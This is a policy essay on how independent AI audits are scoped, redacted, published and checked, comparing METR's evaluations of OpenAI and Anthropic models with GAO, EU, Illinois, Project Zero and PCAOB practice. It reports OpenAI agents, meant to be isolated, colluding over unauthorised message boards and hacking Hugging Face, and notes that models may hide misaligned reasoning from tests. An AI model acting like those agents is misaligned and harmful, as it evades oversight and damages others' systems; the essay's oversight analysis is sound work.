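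The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and the results trustworthy, but thought the project should not be a model for future work with companies. Meta's employees handled the raw data and knew what data existed, while the academics could ask only for what they knew about. Meta had also designed how the two sides worked together, and this affected which studies went ahead and in what order.

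A later dispute supports his concern. One of the experiments replaced some users' normal, algorithm-ranked feeds with posts in chronological order, and found no significant effect on political polarisation. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, while the experiment was running. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news from untrustworthy sources in the normal feed fell by about a quarter. Nobody had censored the original paper, but Meta controlled the algorithm under study, and its changes may have meant that the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually clean version of the ranked one.

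An AI developer decides which version of a model the auditor gets and which logs exist, and under a voluntary agreement it usually helps choose the questions. A right to publish should therefore include the right to report what the auditor asked for and didn't get.

### What AI evaluators may publish

Evaluators' contracts are rarely public, but OpenAI published excerpts from several of its own in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). One excerpt lets evaluators use their work for research and academic publication only if OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause lets it block publication. Another excerpt treats the evaluator's work and the terms of the agreement as OpenAI's confidential information, so an evaluator bound by it might not be free to reveal that OpenAI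 had blocked a report.

OpenAI reviewed METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 before METR released it. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what was removed: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background about an interim report. He said that none of the removals affected the report's conclusions or tone.

METR says OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of METR's evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR had an "informal understanding" that the team would check for confidential material and not interfere with conclusions about safety, and it says OpenAI kept to this. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

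METR deserves credit for that warning, which few auditors would print at the top of their own work. But the informal understanding is weak protection, because it has not been tested by a finding that a model was too dangerous to release. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk, and it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol reached OpenAI's critical threshold for AI that can improve itself. Involving the communications team is also hard to justify if the only purpose is to protect secrets, since engineers and lawyers are better placed to spot them.

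The review of gpt-oss shows how a confidentiality rule can affect criticism. METR had asked OpenAI for clear capability criteria. METR's draft discussed OpenAI's response and mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so it asked METR to remove the reference. The loss was small because METR kept the criticism itself, but readers got less of the evidence for it.

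A more serious case came in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms under which two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another non-profit, examined what happened. The investigators could always disclose the broad scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each removal, and according to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

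Those terms are better than the contract excerpts because readers learn about the restrictions and get the investigators' opinion of them. The investigators also published findings unfavorable to OpenAI, including that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had shared messages and that roughly 700 joined the attack.

But OpenAI influenced more than the handling of secrets. After receiving its feedback, the investigators corrected the report and edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Their private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Paraphrases are harder for outsiders to check, especially as evidence of what an agent intended.

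The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They wrote that this pressure affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. The pressure is the self-interest threat from the accountants' code, and it arose even though the investigators took no payment. They did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

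Wagner's criticism applies here too. OpenAI set the period under investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as July 7 to 13, while Wijk and colleagues give June 26 to July 13, with nearly all the records dating from July 7 or later. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13, but both were out of scope. The agreement listed seven questions and excluded the ones that mattered most to many readers: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

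OpenAI had a reason for the end date, because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. It also invited the investigators back twice when they pointed out gaps in their data, and it extended the visit from two days to six. A developer trying only to hide things would probably not have done that. The investigators could still have written an honest report that left out the worst of what happened.

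METR (2025) reviewed both the full and redacted drafts of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, and told readers that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but disputed part of the argument, because it thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory carry out significant misaligned reasoning without the tests revealing it. The published disagreement shows that Anthropic didn't suppress all criticism, but METR does not say in its summary whether the review needed Anthropic's approval.

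The UK AI Security Institute decides what to release, within limits, and has no duty to publish everything it finds. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published under its earlier name, it said it would publish a selection of its results and hold back proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. In May 2024 it released results for five models under colour names such as "Red" and "Purple", so readers learned that all five had weak safeguards but not which companies had made them. It has since become more open. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites the institute's evaluation of GPT-5.5, in which testers found a single attack method that defeated the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The institute relies on developers for early access.

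Industry guidance says little about this right. The Frontier Model Forum does not mention a right to publish. It wants outside assessors to judge independently and report their results comprehensively, and it also recommends confidentiality agreements and giving assessors only the minimum information they need. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is more useful on what a report should contain. It asks evaluators to disclose which version they tested, how much computing they used and how they checked for cheating, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". It does not cover who decides whether such a concern is valid, or who approves the report.

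| Work | Developer's power over the text | Who set the scope |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models | Veto over conclusions that rest on non-public information | METR, within the access OpenAI gave |
| METR's review of gpt-oss testing | Approval before publication | OpenAI |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Removal of any non-public information | OpenAI and the investigators |
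| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Not stated in METR's summary | Anthropic's own report |
| UK AI Security Institute's evaluations | Not public | The institute, within the access developers give |

### When a company quotes its own audit

A company that controls an audit report can advertise its findings while restricting how others use it. HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants from recorded video interviews. In January 2021, it announced that an outside audit by ORCAA, mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm, had found that its assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. To read the audit, people had to accept HireVue's terms, which restricted what they could do with it.

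Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit report and explained in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that the audit had covered only the software's use in assessing early-career candidates. He didn't think it supported the broad claim that HireVue's assessments were unbiased. HireVue had let the public apply a true statement about one product to its whole range, and the company's restrictions made that harder to notice.

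A developer can mislead even more easily if it orders several audits and releases only the best. Suppose half of all models have a serious flaw and an audit gives the right answer 80% of the time. If auditors publish every report, a clean one means an 80% chance that the model is sound. Now suppose the developer can veto publication, orders three audits and releases one clean report if it gets any. A sound model will get at least one clean report 99% of the time, and a flawed one will get at least one 49% of the time. A clean report now means only a 67% chance that the model is sound, but readers who don't know about the other audits will still assume 80%. This calculation assumes that the three auditors make mistakes independently. If they tended to miss the same flaws, ordering more audits would help the developer less.

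In 2005, medical journal editors began requiring researchers to register trials before starting them, so that unpublished results would be easier to notice. A public register of AI audits could list the auditor, the model and the questions on the day work begins. If no report followed, people would ask why. The register would also have to include audits that the developer cancelled, or developers could easily avoid it by cancelling.

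Auditors also need the freedom to correct a company that misuses their work. Confidentiality can prevent this even after publication. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff to base any comments about developers only on public information. This is sensible for an organisation that handles secrets from several rivals. But if a developer exaggerated a METR finding and the evidence against the exaggeration was confidential, METR would have trouble explaining what was wrong. A contract could let the auditor state publicly that a company's description of the audit is misleading, even when the auditor can't explain why.

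Some readers made a similar complaint about the Hugging Face investigation. In the comments on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one argued that OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without submitting to one. The reader praised the investigators and blamed the terms they worked under. The criticism is a little unfair to OpenAI, since the report was far more informative than silence would have been, but the word "independent" in the title suggests more freedom than the investigators had.

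### Will developers refuse access?

The main objection to free publication is that developers won't give access to anyone who can embarrass them. An evaluator who refuses all pre-publication review may keep full control over its report but get too little access to find anything new. METR takes this objection seriously and describes its work with OpenAI as a way to try out third-party evaluation without the friction of formal oversight. That may well have been the right choice at an early stage.

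METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* gives some idea of the trade-off between freedom to publish and access to confidential information. It lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. The other three, which had no company involvement, covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody could veto those three reports, but METR also had no confidential information to include in them.

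Criticism has not ended METR's access so far. After disputing part of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by November 2026. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026, two months after the Hugging Face report, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. Developers evidently tolerate some unfavorable findings, but this may be because METR is well known and excluding it would look bad. A small, little-known evaluator would not have that protection. Developers also agreed to these projects knowing that METR is careful with their secrets, so the record can't show how they would treat an evaluator who rejected review altogether.

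Medicine offers a partial answer, which is for evaluators to insist on the same terms together. *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (Mello, Clarridge and Studdert, 2005) reports that more than 85% of the US medical schools surveyed said they would reject a contract that let the sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish it. Companies kept paying universities to run trials. But half of the schools would still let the sponsor write the first draft, and companies could use commercial firms instead. *Uneasy Alliance* (Bodenheimer, 2000) reports that universities' share of industry money for trials fell from 80% in 1991 to 40% in 1998, mostly because commercial firms were faster and cheaper.

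AI evaluators are in a weaker position than those universities. Drug companies needed the journals because doctors read them, whereas an AI developer can reach its customers by publishing results on its own website. A shared standard such as the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 could help if large customers or insurers refused to accept evaluations that didn't follow it.

Where a law guarantees access, the developer can't refuse it, and the objection narrows to one about candour. A company that expects a hostile report may hand over only what the law requires and tell its staff to say as little as possible. By contrast, Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and OpenAI assembled new datasets at their request.

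AI law could copy the way the United States investigates air crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board lets the aircraft's manufacturer help gather facts and propose findings, but the board decides what the report says. US law bars lawyers from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though they can still use the facts that investigators collect. The company therefore has less to fear from talking openly, even though it has no power over the text. The drawback is that an injured person can't use the board's expert conclusions in court.

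California's SB 813 lets developers use recognised audits in their defence in court, which gives them a reason to want control over what the auditor writes. The law should at least require developers who use audits this way to disclose every audit they commissioned and let the auditor publish the conclusions of each one.

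## Redactions, deadlines and the developer's reply

An auditor who is free to publish still has to check the facts, remove anything too dangerous or secret to print, hear the developer's reply and choose a publication date. Even without a veto, a developer can use any of these steps to weaken a finding or delay it until it no longer matters.

### Checking the facts

The developer's staff can catch mistakes in a draft, such as a claim that a safety filter failed when the test ran on an older version of it. The auditor should decide which corrections to accept, because the developer can abuse this review by presenting disagreements as errors. Dated records could disprove the statement "the developer took 11 weeks to fix the flaw", but a request to delete "slow" from "the developer was slow to fix the flaw" disputes a judgement rather than correcting a fact. A developer can also send 300 trivial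 comments or keep promising a document that will clear everything up. Auditors can abuse the review too, by ignoring a valid correction that would spoil a dramatic finding.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) holds an "exit conference" with the audited agency to make sure its facts are correct and complete, and then sends a written draft for comment. GAO's 2004 protocols generally give the agency 7 to 30 calendar days to respond, depending on the work and on what Congress needs. Title 31 of the U.S. Code allows more than 30 days only if the agency shows that the extra time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate. If the agency misses its deadline, GAO is not allowed to delay the report.

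Two other rules make it hard for an agency to get a finding softened in secret. Before sending the draft to the agency, GAO notifies the members of Congress who asked for the work and offers them a copy, so they can compare it with the final version. Title 31 also requires the final report to state any significant changes GAO made because of the agency's comments, and why.

An AI audit body could easily copy both rules by giving the regulator a sealed copy of the draft before the developer sees it. Because the regulator could compare that draft with the published report, the auditor would have a reason to resist pressure over wording and could cite it to the developer. The sealed copy could leak, which matters more for a report on stolen model weights than for one on farm subsidies. It should therefore leave out the most dangerous technical details.

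### What to remove and what to keep

A redaction is the visible removal of specific information from a published report. Developers may ask for one because the information is hazardous, would help someone break into their systems, or is a trade secret. They may also ask because the information makes them look bad, which is not a good reason.

| Material | Example | What readers should still get |
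|---|---|---|
| Hazardous detail | The prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus | The fact that such a prompt exists, how often it worked and how hard it was to find |
| Security information | The name of a server through which thieves could reach the weights | The type of weakness now, and the name once the developer has fixed it |
| Trade secret | The exact mix of data used to train the model | A general description |
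| Embarrassing conclusion | "Managers approved the release before reading the test results" | The whole sentence |

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default but lists similar exceptions. It also suggests withholding test questions, because developers might train later models on them and make the test useless. Instead of publishing a dangerous set of questions, evaluators can describe how they built and checked it, perhaps with some harmless made-up examples. ISED distinguishes between what the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers should see, so a good reason to keep something from the public is not automatically a reason to keep it from a regulator.

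Some redacted information becomes harmless over time, such as the name of a server the developer has since replaced. Redactions made for security reasons should therefore have an end date, after which the developer must publish the information or explain why it is still sensitive, as a recipe for a nerve agent would be.

Sentences that are both sensitive and embarrassing are the hardest to handle. For example, "The password protecting the weights is shared by 212 employees" would interest a thief and alarm customers. The auditor can immediately report that the protection of the weights fell short of the developer's own rules, then add the detail about the password after the developer has changed it. Competitors might quote the initial conclusion in their advertising, but it would not help them build a better model or help a thief steal the weights.

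EU law has a more formal way to separate confidential information from findings that are merely embarrassing. The Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to publish their yearly audits, and European Commission guidance sets out when information in them counts as confidential. The information must be known to only a limited number of people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interest harmed must be "objectively worthy of protection", which involves weighing it against the public interest in publication.

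In the earlier example, testers got past a model's safeguards in 31 of 100 attempts. That figure might meet the conditions on limited knowledge and serious harm, since few people know it and the developer could lose a lot of business if it were published. But a company's interest in hiding safeguard failures from its customers is not worthy of protection, so the figure should stay in the report.

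### Who makes the redactions in Illinois

In Illinois, the developer controls almost everything that happens after the auditor finishes. A law enacted by the Illinois General Assembly requires the developer to publish the report on its own website within 30 days of receiving it, with a high-level summary and "appropriate redactions", both of which the developer prepares. It may redact only what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must also describe and justify the redactions as far as possible without revealing what they protect.

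Embarrassment is not on that list, so a developer that blacked out a damaging conclusion to avoid it would break the law. But the state would struggle to catch the violation, because the copy the developer must send to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general is redacted. Another clause gives both offices access to the report on request, but also "with redactions", so it seems to add nothing.

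*The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The enacted text supports this reading, though it exempts any unredacted audit report that the agency or the attorney general holds from the state's freedom of information law. Legislators evidently expected that the state might obtain such a report, but they did not say how.

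The attorney general could probably demand the full text in a lawsuit. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the evidence should still exist. But the attorney general would need grounds to sue, and the best evidence of excessive redaction would be in the redacted passages. The auditor knows what those passages contain but might not be free to complain, because the Act lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements on her.

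A small amendment would solve much of this. The auditor could send the full report to the attorney general on the day she sends it to the developer, and state publicly whether she agrees with the redactions. METR made such a statement about Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, which gave readers more reason to trust the redactions. The drawback is that a state office would hold details foreign spies might want, but it could read the report on the developer's premises instead of keeping a copy.

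The summary deserves as much attention as the redactions, because many people will read nothing else. A developer could write that its auditor found it in "substantial compliance" and leave out three serious departures from its safety rules. The Act may prohibit such a summary, since it forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a selective summary might still be legal, and it would be simpler to have the auditor write the summary.

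### Who makes them in the EU

The secretariat of the EU's scientific panel on AI, rather than the panel itself, publishes the panel's opinions. The AI Office and the European Commission's research centre run the secretariat, which must post the opinions on a public website "without undue delay". The Commission's rules make an exception where publication would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union".

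The rules do not define strategic interests. If the panel found that Europe's leading model was unsafe, an official might sincerely believe that publishing the opinion would make it harder for Europe to compete with the United States and China. The exception also does not require the secretariat to publish the rest of an opinion when only part of it is sensitive, so the secretariat might withhold 40 harmless pages because of one secret paragraph. Panel members could object, but the Commission can dismiss them for revealing confidential information.

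The gap is even larger for the experts whom the Commission appoints to test particular models, because the July 2026 regulation on those evaluations sets no duty to publish the results. The regulation gives the Commission extensive access to a model, but the public depends on the Commission's willingness to report what it finds.

The Digital Services Act offers a better system. As in Illinois, the audited company makes the redactions, but regulators get the complete report with reasons for each redaction. According to the European Commission, companies should black out text instead of deleting it, so readers can see how much is missing. Companies cannot claim that a whole risk assessment is confidential, and vague or generic reasons do not count. If the Commission thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can treat the redaction as an infringement of the law.

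### Secret annexes and a referee

Government auditors often put secrets in a separate document. GAO, for example, may issue a classified or sensitive report to authorized readers and a public version with a notice that material has been left out. The contents page of GAO's 2019 protocols lists the audited agency's review for classified or sensitive material separately from its comments on the draft. This separation is worth copying because someone other than the people who dislike the conclusions can then check for secrets. OpenAI, by contrast, gave its communications team a say over the text of some of METR's reports.

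An AI audit could put attack prompts, server names and extracts from internal documents in an annex. Every conclusion should be in the main report, or the developer will argue for moving the worst ones to the annex. Government audits have a similar weakness, because the audited agency often decides what is classified and may be tempted to classify its own failures.

Auditors and developers will still sometimes disagree. An auditor who always makes the final decision might publish something dangerous because she does not see how a chemist could use it. A neutral referee, such as a retired judge with a security clearance and a technical adviser, could settle these disputes. EU competition cases already have a similar official, the hearing officer, who rules on disagreements over business secrets.

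In proceedings to fine AI developers, the European Commission itself decides disputes over what counts as secret. Its July regulation lets it require a company to justify every claim of secrecy, provide a version with the secrets clearly redacted and briefly describe what each redaction removes. If the company does not do so, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has one week to object. The Commission can then issue a decision with reasons, but it must wait at least another week before disclosing anything, which gives the company a chance to go to court.

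These rules would work well for audits, though the referee should be someone other than the official who might fine the developer. When in doubt, the referee should withhold hazardous details such as attack methods, because she can release them later but can't take them back once they are published. She should publish conclusions and alleged trade secrets unless the developer proves that they should be withheld.

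A developer could try to overwhelm the referee with redaction requests. If it made 400 and each took 15 minutes to consider, she would need 100 hours, or more than two working weeks. She could instead examine 40 chosen at random. If most of those had no good justification, she could reject the rest, except for passages that the auditor also considered dangerous. A developer that expected this would be more careful about what it asked for.

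### When the report comes out

A publication deadline prevents a developer from suppressing a finding by delaying it. How well it works depends on when the period starts, who publishes the finding, and what happens if the deadline is missed.

| Rule | When the clock starts | Time allowed | Who publishes | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | The developer receives the report | 30 days | Developer | The attorney general can seek a penalty |
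| Digital Services Act | The platform receives the report | 3 months | Platform | Regulators can act against the platform |
| EU scientific panel | Not stated | "Without undue delay" | Secretariat | No stated consequence |
| Google Project Zero | The team reports the flaw to the vendor | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely fix | Project Zero | Project Zero publishes anyway |

The Illinois Act's 30-day deadline is less strict than it looks because the Act does not say when the auditor must finish. A developer could spend months arguing over drafts before it officially receives the report and the 30 days begin. It can also choose to publish on any day within the 30, such as Christmas Eve or the day it launches a popular new model.

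The three months that the Digital Services Act allows for publication come on top of a yearly audit cycle. The first audits covered a period that began in August 2023, and companies had until late August or early September 2024 to complete them. A platform could then wait until about the start of December to publish. A user might therefore have read about a failure from September 2023 about 15 months after it happened. If an AI developer released a new model every few months, a report on the same schedule would often describe a model that customers no longer used.

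Software security has a stricter tradition. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to give users a fix. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, Project Zero publishes that day, though a vendor that needs slightly longer can ask for up to 14 extra days. If criminals are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

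Google Project Zero (2019), a Q&A last updated in July 2025, explains that Google's researchers adopted deadlines because, in more than a decade of letting vendors choose the disclosure date, many fixes had taken over six months and some had never come. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before the deadline expired, counting the extra days. Google had extended the deadline beyond the normal rules in only 10 cases, including that of Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors (216 days).

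These figures do not prove that the deadline caused the improvement, because there was no comparison group and software companies may have become faster for other reasons. But one vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy. Vendors also probably work faster when they know that requests for more time rarely succeed.

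An AI audit body should copy Project Zero's automatic release but withhold some of the details that Project Zero would publish. The team argues that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers little, because it usually reveals only one part of an attack and the rest takes skill and effort. But anyone could copy and paste a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Developers may also be unable to fix some weaknesses in a model within 90 days. The deadline should therefore apply to the finding, including how often the safeguards failed, but the referee can keep the method secret for longer.

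Some people now think that even 90 days is too long for software. OODA Loop's *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead*, published in May 2026, features a security worker's argument that language models have cut the timelines behind the policy to almost nothing, and that companies should patch every critical flaw immediately. AI developers also report flaws to others. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out principles for reporting weaknesses that its models find in other people's software, and refers to the speed of AI tools as a new challenge. A developer that expects others to act quickly on its reports has a weak case for demanding unlimited time to deal with its own flaws.

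Project Zero now also names the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, before it publishes the details. Willis (2025) explains that fixes often reach users late because the supplier of a component has a fix before the companies that build on that component pass it on. In November 2026, Project Zero's list included flaws in Apple's software, reported on October 30, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

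An AI audit body could announce its publication dates in the same way. Businesses that use a model would know a report was coming, and the developer could not quietly postpone it. An announcement might cause unnecessary alarm, so the body should make one for every audit, whether the findings are good or bad.

### The developer's reply

A factual check lets the developer correct mistakes, and a right of reply lets it dispute the auditor's judgement in its own words. Allowing a reply is fairer to the developer, because a critical report could drive away customers and the auditor might be wrong. It can also help readers. If the developer admits most of the facts and disputes only their importance, readers can trust those facts more.

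The main arguments for limiting replies are that they can delay a report and weaken its effect. A developer that needs months of legal work before it can publish a reply will ask for that time. It could also answer a clear ten-page report with 200 pages of technical objections, giving busy readers the impression that experts disagree. Even a weak reply can have this effect if it sounds confident.

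GAO typically prints an agency's letter in an appendix, along with its own response to any disputed points, so that the reply doesn't dilute the findings. If the agency is right, GAO changes the report, and if not, it explains why.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examines the Fund's own work. IMF staff and managers can comment on its evaluations but cannot rewrite them. Under the office's terms of reference, a published evaluation normally includes comments from management and staff, and the Executive Board's conclusions from discussing it. Readers can therefore see the findings and management's answer without having to guess whether management changed the wording. The Board can still decide against publication in exceptional circumstances, which weakens the arrangement.

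Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that receives recommendations from its auditor must publish an "audit implementation report" that responds to them and gives its reasons for each one it does not follow. This is more useful than a general defence. The auditor's conclusions remain in a separate document. The audit report published by the social media company X (2025) also separates the auditor's report from the company's management statement, which helps readers see who wrote what.

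Under the EU's rules for fining AI developers, a developer gets at least 21 days to answer the European Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission can extend the deadline if the developer gives good reasons before it expires, but does not have to consider a late answer. The answer may not exceed 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or about 40,000 words in total, not counting annexes that only contain evidence. It must also be correct, complete and not misleading.

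Such generous limits make sense when a company may be fined 3% of its worldwide turnover. An audit report carries no fine, so two weeks and five pages should be enough for most replies. The developer could still publish a longer response on its own website. The duty not to mislead should also apply to audit replies, because a developer would otherwise have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

Some developers will refuse to accept that a problem exists. When a vendor tells Google's Project Zero that it will not fix a reported flaw, the team publishes the details with its own assessment of the vendor's response. Project Zero says vendors have since become better at judging the reports they receive. An audit body could do the same, but it should still keep hazardous methods out of the public version.

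### A timetable for one disputed finding

Suppose a panel has tested whether someone could steal a developer's model. Its draft contains this passage: "A tester posing as a thief copied 40 gigabytes of the model's weights to an outside computer through server K7. No alarm went off. The developer's protection against theft does not meet its own safety framework." The developer objects to all three sentences.

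| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The panel gives the regulator a sealed copy of the draft and sends the draft to the developer. A public register announces that the report will appear on day 45. |
| 10 | The developer sends its corrections and redaction requests. A log shows that an alarm did go off, but that a security officer dismissed it after four minutes. The developer also asks the panel to remove the server's name, the amount copied and the conclusion. |
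| 14 | The panel corrects the sentence about the alarm and agrees to withhold the server's name. It refuses the other two requests. |
| 16 | The developer appeals to the referee. |
| 21 | The referee lets the developer withhold the amount, because it shows how much data can leave before the network blocks the transfer. She keeps the conclusion in the report, because it would not help a thief get in. |
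| 22 | The panel sends the developer the final text. |
| 36 | The developer's reply is due. It argues that its framework promises only to detect theft, and that the alarm did so. |
| 40 | The panel adds a one-page answer, quoting the framework's promise to "detect and stop" theft. |
| 45 | The panel publishes the report, the reply, its answer, and a list of the changes and redactions, whether or not the developer has replied. |
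| 90 | The panel publishes the server's name and the amount copied, unless the referee decides that this would still be dangerous. |

On day 45, the public would read: "A tester posing as a thief copied [amount withheld until day 90] of the model's weights to an outside computer through [server name withheld until day 90]. An alarm went off, but a security officer dismissed it after four minutes. The developer's protection against theft does not meet its own safety framework."

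The check improved the report by correcting the draft's mistake about the alarm. The correction did not help the developer much, since ignoring an alarm is hardly better than not having one. The developer also has a reason to fix the server before day 90.

Under the Illinois rules, the developer could have removed the first two sentences itself, citing cybersecurity. It might even have removed the conclusion, arguing that publishing it would show thieves the company was an easy target. The attorney general would have received the same version as the public and might never have learned about the dismissed alarm.

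Forty-five days would be too long if real thieves were already using the server. In that case, the panel should tell the developer and the regulator the same day and, like Project Zero, allow only seven days for a fix. The regulator could act sooner. In the EU, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects.

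A developer may have a good reason to need more time, for example if the only engineer who understands a system is ill. The referee could allow a single extension of up to seven days, and the public register would show the new date and who asked for it. The panel should not grant extensions itself, because developers would pressure its members to agree.

Pre-release tests are harder to fit into this timetable, since few developers will wait 45 days after testing ends to release a model. The panel could issue a one-page statement on release day that lists its main findings and marks any that the developer disputes, then publish the full report on the normal date. Until then, the developer should not be allowed to advertise that the model has passed an audit.

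## Who checks the audit body

The safeguards described so far prevent a developer from dismissing an auditor, cutting her fee, shutting her out or blocking her report, even when she is wrong. A panel can therefore publish a mistaken report on day 45 over the developer's objections. An incompetent panel member stays for the full seven-year term, and a member who has come to share the views of a rival developer, a funder or a minister has the same protection as an honest one.

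Outside checks on the audit body most need to catch mistakes that favor the developer. If a report is unfairly harsh, the developer will complain in its reply. But suppose a tester who knows too little chemistry reads a model's answer about nerve agents, doesn't see that the method would work, and reports that the model gave no useful help. Customers can't know that she is wrong, and the developer benefits from the mistake.

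| Check | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registration or licensing | Only people on an official list may audit, and the state can strike them off | Bad work that nobody reports |
| Inspection of files | Inspectors read the auditor's records and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Convincing forgeries |
| Liability | People harmed by a careless audit can sue the auditor | Harm that nobody can trace to the audit |
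| Published methods | Outsiders repeat the tests | Tests that need secret access or dangerous questions |
| Second auditor | Another auditor examines the same developer, and someone compares the results | Mistakes that both auditors make |

These checks also cost the auditor some independence, since anyone who can strike her off or read her files can put pressure on her.

### Doing the work twice

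Evaluations are the easiest part of an audit to check, because a second team can run the same test. The auditor has to publish which version of the model she tested, how many attempts she made and how she scored the answers. Even then, a repeat won't match exactly because, as Fathom explains in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, the same input can produce different outputs by chance.

Suppose one team gets past a model's safeguards in 31 of 100 attempts and a second team does so in 24. This doesn't show that either team was careless, because chance alone would produce a gap of at least seven between two equally good teams more than a quarter of the time. If the second team had succeeded only 10 times, someone would need to find out why.

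A second auditor also makes it riskier to hide a problem. In the earlier worked example, honesty was the better strategy only if the chance of exposure was above 15%. If a second auditor re-examined one audit in four and noticed 80% of hidden problems, that alone would make the chance of exposure 20%.

Judgements are harder to compare than test results, and a single disagreement between two auditors proves little, but a pattern of disagreements can be evidence that one is more lenient. If each auditor were equally likely to be the more lenient in any disagreement, the one chosen by the developer would be more lenient in at least nine out of ten disagreements only about 1% of the time.

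### What inspectors find in audit files

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator that Congress created after Enron, has the longest public record of checking auditors' files. Every year it inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects the others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and some at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). Here, an audit is deficient if the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support her opinion.

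Inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms in 2025, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The table shows the share with deficiencies. The "Big Four" are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, and the global networks are groups of affiliated firms that share a brand.

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
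| Big Four in the US | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Foreign firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |

The overall rate had been 46% in 2023, according to the PCAOB. Audits of brokerage firms, which the board reports separately, had a higher rate. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) puts it at 66% for 2025.

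An audit can have a deficiency even when the company's accounts are right. CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the US audit profession's own association, reports that only one of 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a restatement. This is somewhat reassuring, but companies restate their accounts only when someone finds an error. An auditor who didn't gather the evidence could also be right by luck, and people relying on an AI audit would have no way to know whether that had happened.

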